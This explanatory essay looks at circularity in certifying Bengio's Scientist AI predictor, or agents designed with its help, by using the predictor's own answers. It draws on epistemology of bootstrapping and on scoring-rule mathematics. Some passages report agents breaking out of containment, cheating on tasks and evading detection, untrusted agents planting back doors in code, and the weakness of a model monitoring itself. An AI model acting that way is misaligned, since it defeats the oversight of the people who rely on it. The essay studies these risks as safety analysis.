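# Circularity in certifying an AI predictor, or the agents it helps design, with its own answers

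## The predictor, the agents it would help build, and where the circle arises

A non-agentic predictor is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that takes a question and a context and returns a probability. Its designers give it no goals and no way to act on the world. Some plans for safe AI start from such a system because it seems less dangerous than an agent, which is an AI system that plans and acts to achieve a goal. People would ask the predictor about the world, use it to check actions that agents propose, and eventually use its answers to design better agents. The circularity arises when people also use those answers to decide whether the predictor, or an agent it helped design, is safe to rely on. An unreliable predictor can return a very good score for itself, so the score alone is weak evidence that it is reliable.

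This section concerns the Scientist AI, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed as an alternative to building ever more capable agents. Yoshua Bengio, who won the 2018 Turing Award, founded the Montreal non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop it. The Scientist AI is still mostly a design with some mathematics behind it. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?*

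### How the Scientist AI produces a probability

The design has two parts. A world model proposes explanations of the data, usually as causes and effects, and gives each one a weight. An inference machine then uses the weighted explanations to estimate how probable an answer is. Under Bayes' rule, an explanation's weight is proportional to its prior, which is its probability before the data came in, multiplied by the probability of the data if the explanation is true. Shorter explanations get higher priors, because each extra bit in an explanation's description halves its prior.

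Suppose a laboratory freezer has warmed up overnight and somebody wants to know whether the samples will spoil by Monday. The world model gives a weight of 0.7 to a failing compressor and 0.3 to a door left ajar. If the samples spoil with probability 0.9 in the first case and 0.4 in the second, the inference machine should return 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. Bengio and colleagues consider this averaging safer because a system that commits to one explanation can miss a harm that an equally good explanation predicts. In practice there are far too many explanations to add up, so a neural network approximates the sum.

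A lot also depends on how the designers present the data. Most text only records what somebody claimed, and people lie or make mistakes. So the Scientist AI's data has one form for "someone said X" and another for "X is true", and the system has to work out the probability of the second from all its data. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives the example of Ptolemy, who did write that the Sun goes round the Earth, although it doesn't. If the internet filled up with the sentence "the Earth is flat", a model that imitates text would start repeating it, while the Scientist AI should mostly learn about the people who write it.

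Bengio and colleagues split agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the range of actions open to a system). Their design keeps the intelligence but makes the system non-agentic by limiting its output to probabilities and never rewarding it in training for its answers' effects on the world. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, so two identical queries get the same answer.

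### Three probabilities for one rainy day

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses three symbols for things that are easily confused. Q stands for the answers the trained predictor actually gives. P_n is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow by Bayes' rule from the prior and a data set of n items. Training pushes Q towards P_n. P* is the process that really generates events.

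One of their sample statements is that it rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030. With made-up numbers, suppose the real weather process gives rain a probability of 0.30, so that P* is 0.30. A perfect reasoner with the predictor's prior and data would say 0.22, which is P_n. The network returns 0.25, which is Q. More computing power should bring Q closer to 0.22. It won't bring it to 0.30, because the remaining gap comes from what the data and the prior leave out. (In this example Q happens to be closer to the truth than its own target, which is luck.)

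Bengio and colleagues call the predictor honest if Q approximates P_n without being influenced by the effects of the answer. A predictor that is honest in this sense can still be wrong. People can read only Q, because nobody can compute P_n exactly for interesting questions and nobody has access to P*. Someone who wants to know how far Q is from either of them will find it easiest to ask Q.

### Three intended uses

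The 2025 proposal lists three uses for the predictor. Scientists could use it to speed up research, for example by finding experiments that would best distinguish competing theories. Developers could use it as a guardrail that blocks an agent's action when the predicted risk of harm passes a threshold. Researchers could use it to find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent and, if so, how.

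For this last job, Bengio and colleagues argue that people must be able to trust the helper. An untrusted agent might "fool us into building something that would advance its goals", for instance by proposing code with a hidden back door. The worry has since become less hypothetical. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes recent incidents in which agents broke out of containment, cheated on their tasks and tried to avoid detection. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the danger grows once AI systems write code too complicated for people to read in full.

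In the same interview he sketched how a predictor could turn into an agent. If you ask it for the probability that an action will achieve the user's goal and a safety goal, and repeat this for many actions, the answers give you a policy (a rule for choosing what to do).

This seems like a pretty good reason to prefer the predictor over an agent as a design helper, if the training works as planned. A system without goals has no motive to mislead anybody. But it can still be wrong, and a design can fail because of a gap in the helper's knowledge. Bengio and colleagues want serious red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, for any proposed approach to superintelligence, and they don't propose to rely on the predictor's answers for everything. The circularity is a risk in how people might carry out the plan, especially when outside tests are slow or expensive.

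### What it means to certify

Certifying a system means giving people outside it good reason to rely on it for a stated use at a stated level of risk. Engineers in safety-critical industries do something similar with a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and quotes a definition in which the case covers "a given application in a given operating environment". In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), the case argues that the system is "acceptably safe" for its context, so someone has to decide what is acceptable.

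A claim that the predictor is certified is incomplete unless it specifies for whom, for what use and at what level of risk. A chemist who already trusts the predictor needs no certificate, but a safety officer who doesn't yet trust it needs reasons that don't depend on trusting it. Evidence that the predictor ranks experiments well may be weak evidence that it can spot a fire hazard. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guardrail's threshold is a normative choice for society, so the acceptable level of risk isn't for the predictor to determine.

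### Three circles in one laboratory

Biomedical research is a natural place for this problem to arise. Zitnik (2026) notes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that AI systems already propose experiments in the field and that laboratory tests have confirmed several of their findings. She contrasts biomedicine with mathematics, where checking a candidate solution can cost almost nothing. Each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, so it is tempting to substitute a cheap prediction.

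Suppose an institute wants a laboratory-management agent to order chemicals, book instruments and schedule robots overnight. Its engineers design the agent with the predictor's help. The institute's safety committee will approve the agent for unattended night work only if the chance of a serious injury is below 1 in 10,000 per year. Under the design, the robots combine half-empty waste containers to save space. Some containers hold nitric acid and others hold organic solvents, and mixing the two can produce enough gas to burst the container. Suppose also that the world model gives this reaction far too little weight, and nobody at the institute has noticed.

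The committee might begin by having the engineers ask the predictor for the probability that its estimates of laboratory hazards are accurate to within a factor of two. If it returns 0.97, treating that number as evidence assumes that the predictor is accurate about its own accuracy. By the Scientist AI's own distinction between a claim and a fact, it is a fact that the program returned 0.97, but whether its hazard estimates are accurate is still an open question.

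The design includes a more modest version of this self-report. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the system would put a confidence interval around each probability and reject questions where its answer is unreliable, though he added that the mathematical guarantees don't formally need this. Such intervals can help when the network has roughly the right explanation but gets the details wrong, and are less reassuring when it has missed an explanation altogether. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to looking for mountains with only an altimeter, where you can't be sure you've found them all without visiting every spot. If training never found the acid reaction, the interval around the hazard estimate could be narrow and around the wrong value.

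The predictor can also end up supporting itself by screening its own outputs for harm. Before the waste rule reaches the engineers, ordinary code around the predictor queries it for the probability of harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. Bengio and colleagues compare the two using log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If releasing the answer raises the probability of harm from 0.001 to 0.002, the log-odds increase by about 0.69, and the code withholds the answer if this increase is above the threshold. But because the reaction is missing from the world model, both estimates might be 0.001, in which case the increase is zero and the code releases the waste rule.

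This check assumes that the predictor's harm estimates are right on the very outputs where it may have made a mistake. The 2025 proposal suggests using a separate instance of the Scientist AI as the screener, but an identical copy gives the same answers to the same queries, so it adds no knowledge of chemistry. Asking a different question could still help, because "which waste rule saves the most space?" and "could this rule injure somebody?" may draw on different parts of what the network has learned.

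Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, raised a similar problem about Anthropic using its Mythos model to monitor Mythos. He asked why the company should trust the model as a monitor if it doesn't trust the model already. Bengio agreed, and his main worry was that a monitor with hidden goals could lie. A predictor without goals would avoid that problem. The 2026 safety theorem gives conditions under which training is unlikely to produce a predictor whose screening fails in the coordinated way that serious deception would require. But neither the lack of goals nor the theorem helps the institute much if the predictor has never learned what nitric acid does to solvents.

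Finally, the engineers finish the agent and ask the predictor to rate it. The predictor gives a 1 in 20,000 chance of serious injury per year, well within the committee's limit. That rating depends on the assumption that the world model behind the design contains every hazard that matters for judging it. The reaction was missing from that model, which is why the agent has the waste rule and also why its risk rating is low. The check is therefore not independent of the design, although it looks more like an inspection than the other two checks because the agent is separate from the predictor. The overlap would be even greater in the agents Bengio has in mind, where one neural network would both choose actions and estimate their harm. This check also has less theoretical support. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that the formal safety case for the predictor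 doesn't by itself cover larger agentic systems built on top of it.

A committee member could ask for the justification of any of these numbers, then for the justification of each answer. *Münchhausen trilemma*, an entry in the online reference work nLab, lists the three possible outcomes: circular reasoning, an infinite regress, or a starting point that has no justification of its own. The engineers would be reasoning in a circle if they defended the agent's rating with the predictor's reliability, and the predictor's reliability with its own answers. They would face a regress if they used another predictor to check this one, a third to check the second, and so on forever. Their remaining option is to stop at something they don't justify further. The trilemma is about proof, but the committee needs only good reason at a stated level of risk, so some stopping places are much better than others.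 A chemist who mixes a few drops of the two wastes behind a blast shield also stops somewhere, but what happens in the flask doesn't depend on the predictor's answer.

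## What is wrong with using a source to prove its own reliability

Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought that using reason to prove that reason is reliable was as ridiculous as asking a man whether he is honest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that the question is useless because the man would say yes whether or not he was honest. The institute's engineers do something similar when they defend the predictor with its own answers. Most philosophers agree that something is wrong with this kind of argument, but they disagree about what. Each diagnosis implies something different about which of the predictor's answers the safety committee can use.

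### Two kinds of circular argument

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, separates two ways of arguing in a circle. In the simpler one, which he calls logical circularity, the conclusion is also a premise, as in "The predictor is reliable, therefore the predictor is reliable." This argument is valid, since the conclusion can't be false if the premise is true, but it is useless because anyone entitled to the premise already had the conclusion.

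Epistemic circularity is harder to spot. Suppose you want to show that sense perception is reliable, so you collect a large sample of beliefs people formed by sight and check each one by looking. If somebody believes there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, you look out the window. If 97% of the beliefs turn out to be true, you conclude that perception is reliable. That conclusion isn't among your premises, which are all about particular things like the goldfinch. But you believe the premises only because you trusted your own eyes when you checked them. Using a camera wouldn't avoid the problem, because somebody still has to look at the photograph.

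An epistemically circular argument defends the reliability of a source with premises that people believe only because the source supplied them. Alston's test is to keep asking why anyone should believe the premises. If the answer eventually has to be "because the source is reliable", the argument is epistemically circular. The engineers' appeal to the predictor's 0.97 for its own accuracy is circular in this way if they have no independent support for that figure.

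### The fuel gauge

The standard example comes from a 2000 paper by the philosopher Jonathan Vogel. Roxanne drives a car whose fuel gauge happens to work well, but she has no reason to think that it is reliable or that it isn't. *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett 2013) adds that she can't see into the tank or remember whether she filled it recently.

On the first day the gauge reads "full", so Roxanne believes that the tank is full. She compares this belief with the reading and notes that the gauge was right. On the second day it reads "¼", so she believes that the tank is a quarter full and notes that the gauge was right again. After ten days it has a perfect record, and she concludes that it is reliable. But nobody has checked the fuel level without using the gauge. If it had been stuck on "full" the whole time, she would still have counted ten correct readings out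 of ten.

Philosophers call this bootstrapping. An institute could do it by accident. Suppose the engineers want to test the predictor on 200 waste mixtures, but the laboratory has no time to mix any of them. They ask the predictor whether each mixture will produce gas and type the answers into a spreadsheet. They then fill a second column, headed "outcome", with the predictor's best estimate of what would happen. The columns agree in all 200 rows. An engineer who joined the project later could easily mistake this for a validation study.

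Barnett distinguishes bootstrapping from self-verification, in which somebody asks a source whether it is reliable and believes the answer. The spreadsheet is a case of bootstrapping, and the 0.97 of self-verification.

### The argument, premise by premise

Hardly anyone thinks that Roxanne has gained a good reason to trust her gauge. The trouble is that each step she took looks fine. Barnett lays out the reasoning roughly like this:

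1. When the gauge reads "full", Roxanne has good reason to believe that the tank is full.
2. If she has good reason to believe that, she has good reason to believe that the gauge was right that day.
3. If she has good reason to believe that it was right that day, she has good reason to believe that it made no errors in ten days.
4. If she has good reason to believe that it made no errors in ten days, she has good reason to believe that it is reliable.

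She therefore has good reason to believe the gauge is reliable. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject one of the premises, and rejecting any of them has unwelcome consequences.

You could accept that Roxanne has good reason to believe the tank is full but deny that she has any to believe the gauge was right. You would then have to say that a person can have good reason to believe something and none to believe what obviously follows from it, because she can see that the gauge reads "full", and if the tank is full, that reading is correct. Some cases seem to work this way. A red wall can't be a white wall under red light, yet seeing that a wall looks red doesn't rule out that it is white and lit red. Barnett finds it plausible that in such cases you need some other reason to rule this out before you can trust your eyes about the colour. If the same is true of the gauge, Roxanne needed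 a reason to trust it before she read it.

Another option is to accept each day's reading but reject the conclusion that all ten were correct. Small risks add up, so you can have good reason to believe every claim in a long book and still expect the book to contain a mistake. But ten readings are too few for this to matter much. A gauge that is right 99.9% of the time has about a 99% chance of getting ten readings in a row right.

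The remaining step is the inference from a perfect record to a reliable gauge. A gauge that picks at random among five possible readings would have a (1/5)¹⁰ chance, about one in ten million, of getting ten right in a row. If Roxanne had good reason to believe that all ten readings were correct, it would be very strange for her to keep doubting the gauge.

Barnett therefore rejects the first premise. Roxanne never had good reason to believe that the tank was full, because she had no reason to trust the gauge about anything. This solution seems to have the fewest drawbacks, at least for fuel gauges.

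### Other diagnoses

Vogel aimed his example at reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it (most versions also require that the believer have no evidence against it). Roxanne's gauge, eyesight and logic are all reliable, so reliabilism seems to imply that all her conclusions are justified. Reliabilists can reply that bootstrapping as a whole is an unreliable process, because it leads people to conclude that a gauge is reliable whether or not it is.

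One of Vogel's objections to this reply was that you can make almost any process look reliable or unreliable by describing it more broadly or more narrowly. Briesen, in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*, answers that reliabilists have to solve this problem whatever they think about the Roxanne case. Vogel also asked how a series of reliable steps could add up to an unreliable process.

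Jonathan Weisberg answered that question in 2010 with a rule he called "No-Feedback". Roughly, you may not treat conclusions drawn from your data as new data to support something that the original data didn't support. Roxanne's data are ten gauge readings, and the ten tank levels she inferred from them aren't ten more observations. The same thing happened in the spreadsheet, where the "outcome" column contains no information about chemistry that the predictor didn't already have.

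According to Briesen, Weisberg's rule locates the fault in the last step, where Roxanne generalises from her record. Douven and Kelp, in *Proper bootstrapping*, object that a blanket ban on this type of reasoning is too strict and that fairly modest restrictions would do. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, gives a version of the case in which Roxanne doesn't generalise. She knows her gauge is either always right or always wrong. After one reading she "finds" that the gauge matched the tank, and deduces that it is always right. That is just as bad as the ten-day version, so generalising can't be the whole problem.

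Stewart Cohen thinks the problem extends well beyond reliabilism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that any theory makes knowledge too easy if it lets a source give you knowledge before you know that the source is reliable, because you could then use that knowledge to establish the source's reliability. The obvious remedy is to require people to know that a source is reliable before they learn anything from it. We can meet this requirement for a fuel gauge by checking the tank with a dipstick. We may be unable to meet it for perception because, as Cohen (2010) points out in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, it seems just as reasonable to say that we can't learn that perception is reliable without first perceiving things. If both requirements hold, we could never learn anything through perception. This is a version of an ancient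 sceptical puzzle called the problem of the criterion.

### Tests that cannot be lost

Titelbaum looks at what Roxanne could have known before she began. He starts from an old idea in the philosophy of science, that an investigation can't support a claim if it had no chance of undermining it. He calls an investigation "no-lose" if it meets three conditions:

- Before it starts, you don't have good reason to believe the claim.
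- You know in advance that it won't give you good reason to believe that the claim is false.
- You know in advance that if the claim is true, you will end up with good reason to believe it.

Titelbaum gives the example of a king who has heard an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to entertain the court with stories of his conquests. The jester must tell true stories if the rumour is true and make up convincing ones if it is false. The penalty for disobeying is death, so the king knows he will hear love stories whether or not the rumour is true. Even if the rumour and every story are true, it would be absurd for the king to think that the stories had confirmed the rumour. Titelbaum argues that any theory of justification that allows this kind of confirmation must be wrong.

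Vogel had already offered a counterexample to a complaint like this. The process by which you know that you are conscious can only return the answer yes, and there is nothing wrong with it. Titelbaum replies that this process isn't a no-lose investigation, because as soon as you can wonder whether you are conscious, you already have good reason to believe that you are.

The engineers' spreadsheet fits his definition well, at least if they would accept 200 matches as good evidence. They could have known before typing anything that the columns would agree, since the predictor gives identical answers to identical queries. A dipstick is different because it can come up dry while the gauge reads "full". Titelbaum tentatively suggests that a check is independent partly because the person doing it can tell if the result is bad. Before looking at any results, a committee can ask the engineers what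 they would have seen if the predictor were unreliable.

This diagnosis doesn't cover every case. Asking a source whether it is reliable is a no-lose investigation only if you already know that it will say yes. So the 0.97 could be poor evidence even if this objection doesn't apply to it.

### Trusting a questionable source about anything

Barnett's diagnosis covers both cases. He argues that you may not simply believe a questionable source about anything, including its own reliability. On this view, Roxanne's mistake was to believe the gauge on the first day, and she would have made the same mistake if she had only wanted to know whether she could drive to work.

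He makes this precise with a quantity called expected reliability. Suppose a source is either always right or no better than a coin toss, and you think these are equally likely. Its expected reliability, the chance that its next answer is correct, is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾. If you have no other evidence about the question, you should give the source's answer a probability of ¾. People bootstrap when they treat a source's answers as more certain than its expected reliability allows.

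This can happen even with a source known to be good. Barnett adapts a case from Weisberg in which Charles has a barometer that is equally likely to be 95% or 100% reliable. He should be 97.5% confident in each reading, but he treats each one as certain, counts a hundred correct readings in a hundred days and concludes that the barometer is perfect. A laboratory could make the same mistake with a predictor that had passed some outside tests. If the engineers used its answers as the correct ones when scoring its later work, a 95% reliable predictor would look flawless.

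This is probably the most useful diagnosis for the committee. It would make little sense to reject the predictor's rating of itself but accept its rating of the waste rule if nothing outside the predictor supported either. If outside tests gave the committee good reason to trust the predictor on chemical hazards, its self-rating there wouldn't be worthless just because it is a self-rating.

### Sources that nothing else can check

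There is also a serious case for accepting some circular arguments. Roxanne can check her gas gauge with a dipstick, but we have no independent way to check perception. Alston calls a source "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability has to use premises drawn from that source. He thinks perception, memory and reasoning are plausibly basic. If they are, and every circular argument is worthless, then we have no good argument that any of them is reliable.

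He argues that a circular argument of this kind can still justify its conclusion. Suppose that when you seem to see a tree, and nothing suggests that you are mistaken, you have good reason to believe there is a tree, without first needing good reason to believe that your eyesight is reliable. Then the premises of the goldfinch argument are justified, and you can use them to conclude that perception is reliable. Anyone who also requires a justified belief that eyesight is reliable faces a regress, because seeing the tree and having that belief might not be enough without a justified belief that the combination is reliable, and so on.

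Altschul (2012), in *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem*, argues that people "over-intellectualize" knowledge when they answer the bootstrapping problem by denying that we can learn from a source before knowing that it is reliable. The objection has some force, since a toddler who sees a dog presumably knows that there is a dog without having any beliefs about whether eyesight is reliable.

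*Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* defends a narrower point. If a witness gives a rich body of testimony, you can use it critically to judge how reliable the witness is, and *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* classes this as a benign form of bootstrapping. A long story gives a liar many chances to contradict himself, which a single "yes, I'm honest" does not. (Self-checks that can fail in this way get their own section below.)

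Alston thinks an epistemically circular argument can help somebody who already relies on a source in practice to reach the explicit belief that it is reliable. But he concedes that it can't rationally persuade somebody who doubts the source, because that person will doubt the premises too. In a later book, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he added that a crystal-ball gazer could use the same kind of argument. If crystal balls are reliable, their track record will show it, but telling us so is "to offer a stone instead of bread", since we wanted a way to tell good sources from bad ones. In *Sosa's reflective knowledge*, Battaly (2012) similarly objects that epistemic circularity stops us from distinguishing reliable practices from unreliable ones, and so from turning to the reliable ones.

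### Whether a new predictor is a basic source

A newly built predictor isn't a basic source by Alston's definition, because people knew about nitric acid before anyone trained the predictor, and they can compare its forecasts with what happens in a flask or with weather records. Barnett distinguishes a person's own faculties, which he thinks we may be able to use without first checking them, from outside sources such as fuel gauges and other people. The predictor is clearly an outside source for the safety committee.

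Even if we treated the predictor like perception, Alston's argument would reassure the engineers, who already rely on the predictor every day, but it wouldn't help the committee. Its members don't yet trust the predictor, so they have no reason to accept the argument's premises.

Some of these claims are very hard to check without the predictor. To be 95% confident from experience alone that the agent meets the committee's limit of 1 in 10,000 per year, the institute would need roughly 30,000 years of operation without an injury, or one year without an injury across 30,000 identical laboratories. On questions like this, the predictor may look basic only because an independent check is impractical.

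The comparison with perception fails here too. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alston later defended perception partly on the practical ground that we could give up our basic ways of forming beliefs only with extreme difficulty, if at all. The institute, by contrast, can give up night work tomorrow, keep a person in the room, or forbid the robots to combine waste. If nobody can check a rating, that is a reason to depend on it less. Laboratories would find that harder to do if they had spent twenty years arranging their work around a predictor and had lost the staff who could manage without it.

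### What a self-report is worth in numbers

Some philosophers say that you don't know something if you would have believed it even if it were false. This explains quite well what is wrong with trusting a guru who says he is reliable, since he would say so even if he weren't. But the test is all-or-nothing, and evidence usually comes in degrees. A likelihood ratio measures the degree by dividing the probability of a result if the system is reliable by its probability if the system isn't. Multiplying your odds that the system is reliable by this ratio gives your odds after seeing the result, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

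Suppose the committee thinks the predictor is as likely to be reliable as not, and asks it, "Are you reliable?" With made-up numbers, a reliable predictor answers yes 99% of the time and an unreliable one 97% of the time. A yes multiplies the odds that the predictor is reliable by 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02, which raises the committee's probability from 0.5 to about 0.505. Suppose the committee instead uses an outside test, such as a set of mixtures that a chemist has already tried. If a reliable predictor passes with probability 0.9 and an unreliable one with probability 0.2, a pass multiplies the odds by 4.5 and raises the probability from 0.5 to about 0.82.

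The committee would need 74 independent self-reports to match that one outside test. It can't collect them by repeating the question, because it would get the same answer every time.

Roxanne was going to record ten matches whether or not the gauge was reliable, so her ten-day record has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. If she had checked the gauge against a dipstick, the same ten matches in her notebook would have had a probability of about 0.99 with a reliable gauge and one in ten million with a random one.

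Self-reports can be stronger than this. Barnett describes an island where knights always tell the truth and fools answer at random. A visitor called Carol meets a man who is equally likely to be either. If he says that he is a knight, the ratio is 1/0.5 = 2, because only half the fools would say the same, and her probability should rise from ½ to ⅔. If he says that another islander, also equally likely to be either, is a knight, her probability for that should rise to ¾. His word about himself counts for less here because a fool who answers wrongly about himself always claims to be a knight.

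| Result | Probability if reliable | Probability if unreliable | Likelihood ratio | Probability of being reliable, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten matches when the gauge is compared with itself | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The predictor answers that it is reliable | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.02 | 0.505 |
| An islander says that he is a knight | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 |
| The predictor passes the outside test | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 0.82 |
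| The predictor answers that it is not reliable | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

So a self-report is stronger evidence of reliability if unreliable systems often fail to endorse themselves. Using the predictor's own estimate of how often that happens would bring back the original problem. To measure it independently, the engineers could train some deliberately flawed predictors, for example by leaving a branch of chemistry out of the data, and see what those predictors answer. For this type of flaw, 97% may not be far off, since a gap like the missing acid reaction doesn't necessarily lower the predictor's confidence.

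Carol's island also leaves out sources that are systematically wrong. Barnett considers a source that may be always right, right half the time or always wrong, and gives each possibility a probability of ⅓. If the source is asked whether it is always right, it will say yes if it is always right, but also if it is always wrong. After a yes, the probabilities are ⅖, ⅕ and ⅖. The source is now less likely to be one that is right half the time, but the chance that its next answer is correct is still one half.

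A predictor's report that it is unreliable can be stronger evidence than a report that it is reliable. In the committee's example, a reliable predictor calls itself unreliable 1% of the time and an unreliable one does so 3% of the time, so this answer triples the odds of unreliability and raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.75. On Carol's island, the answer would settle the question, because a knight can't call himself a fool. The committee should therefore take a bad self-rating seriously even if it ignores good ones. It will rarely see a bad one, though, because with these numbers 97 out of 100 unreliable predictors would still answer that they were fine.

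## Why a coherent predictor expects its own probabilities to be right

The figure of 97 out of 100 is made up, but there is a mathematical reason to expect something like it. A predictor is coherent if its probabilities obey the laws of probability. For example, its probabilities of rain and of no rain must add up to one. On the usual measures of accuracy, every coherent predictor expects its own probabilities to score better than any other set. This holds whether or not the predictor has taken the acid reaction into account.

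Here, "expects" refers to an average weighted by the predictor's own probabilities. Anyone can calculate this average, and the word doesn't imply that the predictor has hopes.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events occur about 30% of the time when the forecaster gives them a 30% probability, and the same holds for other percentages (Dawid, 1982, *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*). Dawid cites a 1977 study which found that experienced weather forecasters are mostly well calibrated.

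Forecasts can be calibrated without being useful. Suppose that one in ten of the institute's waste mixtures produces gas. A predictor that returns 0.1 for every mixture, including those that can't produce gas, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which containers to keep apart.

A scoring rule penalizes each forecast based on the outcome. The best known is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't). If the predictor gives a waste rule a 0.1 chance of causing harm, its penalty is 0.81 if the harm occurs and 0.01 if it doesn't. By the predictor's own probabilities, the expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09.

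Suppose a rival forecaster gives the same rule a 0.4 chance of harm. The rival's penalty will be 0.36 if the rule causes harm and 0.16 if it doesn't, so the predictor expects it to be 0.1 × 0.36 + 0.9 × 0.16 = 0.18, twice its own. But if rules like this one really cause harm 40% of the time, the rival's average penalty will be lower than the predictor's.

| Forecast of harm | Average penalty if harm has a probability of 0.1 | Average penalty if harm has a probability of 0.4 |
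|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the predictor) | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 (the rival) | 0.18 | 0.24 |

If you think an event has probability p, the expected Brier penalty of a forecast r is p(1 − p) + (p − r)². The first term doesn't depend on r, and the second is zero only if r equals p. The Brier penalty is therefore a strictly proper rule, meaning that every coherent forecaster expects their own probabilities to do better under it than any others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, philosophers who study accuracy now mostly assume strictly proper rules.

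A proper scoring rule makes a predictor expect its own probabilities to score best, and the same property makes the rule safe to train on. Suppose the engineers instead penalised the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, without squaring it. A predictor that thinks harm has a probability of 0.1 would then expect a penalty of 0.18 for saying 0.1 and only 0.10 for saying 0, so training would reward it for reporting small risks as zero.

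### Immodest methods

The philosopher David Lewis noticed the problem in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), before most of this literature existed. Someone who wants the most accurate method for learning from evidence already needs a method to estimate how accurate each one is, and different methods may recommend different winners. Lewis compares this to consumer magazines that each publish a ranking of consumer magazines, where a reader would have to know which magazine to read before using its ranking to choose one.

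Lewis calls a method "immodest" if, by its own estimates, no rival is more accurate. He also uses the example of a crystal-gazer, who looks into her ball and sees that crystal-gazing is reliable. Her method is immodest, but that is no reason to trust it. He thinks immodesty is necessary, though not sufficient, for a method you can go on trusting. If you completely trusted a method that wasn't immodest, you would have to switch to a rival that it estimates to be more accurate.

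Requiring a method to recommend itself can even pick out a terrible one. Lewis looked at a family of methods from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, which estimate how common something is by adding imaginary observations to the real ones. Suppose the institute has opened one container and found it harmless. If a method adds two imaginary containers, one harmless and one dangerous, it gives a probability of 2/3 that the next container is harmless. If it adds none, it gives a probability of 1. Lewis proved that, on one of Carnap's measures of accuracy, exactly one method in the family is immodest, meaning that it recommends itself, on any given sample. If everything in the sample is of the same kind, that method is the one that adds no imaginary observations, so a single harmless container is enough for it to give a probability of 1 that the next is harmless.

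Lewis suggested re-examining his other assumptions, including the measure of accuracy, rather than giving up immodesty. Later philosophers often started from immodesty and required a measure on which every coherent set of probabilities is immodest, which amounts to requiring strict propriety. Pérez Carballo explains in *Generalized Immodesty Principles in Epistemic Utility Theory* that this requirement is usually motivated in part by the idea that any coherent set of probabilities can sometimes be rational.

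The safety committee therefore can't treat the predictor's preference for its own numbers as evidence that they are accurate. If two predictors are both coherent and only one has learned the acid reaction, both will prefer their own harm estimates to any list the committee shows them, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. If a predictor instead expects a listed alternative to beat its own answers, the committee can conclude that it isn't coherent and that training must have left it some way from its target.

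### Rivals that know more

This result covers only rivals whose forecasts the predictor has already taken into account, so a coherent predictor need not expect to be the best forecaster in the world. If a respected chemist says 0.4, learning this might well move the predictor's own answer from 0.1 to 0.3. Its preference for its own forecast over hers then applies to the 0.3, not the original 0.1.

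A coherent predictor can expect a rival to be more accurate than itself if the rival will learn something first. *A modesty proposal* (Carr, 2019) describes a "credal gamble", in which you agree now to adopt whichever probability fits the facts that come in. In Carr's simplest case, you end up certain of whichever answer is true. If you are unsure of the answer now, you expect the gamble to make you more accurate than keeping your present opinion would, even though you can't say what your new opinion will be.

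Most evidence is less decisive, but the result is similar. Suppose the predictor gives a mixture a 0.1 chance of producing gas, and a chemist can do a quick test that is right 90% of the time whether or not the mixture is dangerous. By the predictor's own figures, the test will come back positive with probability 0.18, and the chance of gas should then rise to 0.5. Otherwise it should fall to about 0.012. Someone who waits for the test has an expected Brier penalty of about 0.055, compared with 0.09 for the predictor's present answer. A perfectly coherent predictor could therefore advise the committee to ask the chemist. The rival could also be a later predictor with more data or more time to compute.

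But the predictor can't expect the better-informed answer to be higher or lower than its own on average. Weighted by how likely each test result is, the chemist's two possible answers average 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.012, which is about 0.1, the same as the predictor's own answer. If the predictor expected the chemist's answer to be higher on average, it should already have raised its own. Carr describes a similar case, in which Jane is reliably warned that somebody has put an undetectable drug in her tea. The drug makes people's opinions either too confident or not confident enough. Jane gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.5, and the warning gives her good reason to doubt this number but no reason to raise it rather than lower it.

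### Dawid's theorem

So far this has been about single forecasts. Dawid proved something that sounds much stronger, which is that a coherent Bayesian forecaster is certain of being well calibrated in the long run. His theorem has four conditions:

- The forecaster's probabilities all come from one fixed, coherent distribution, updated by whatever the forecaster has learned so far.
- Before each new forecast, the forecaster finds out how the earlier events turned out.
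- Whoever picks the days on which to test the forecaster may use anything known the day before, but not the outcome itself.
- The test goes on to include infinitely many days.

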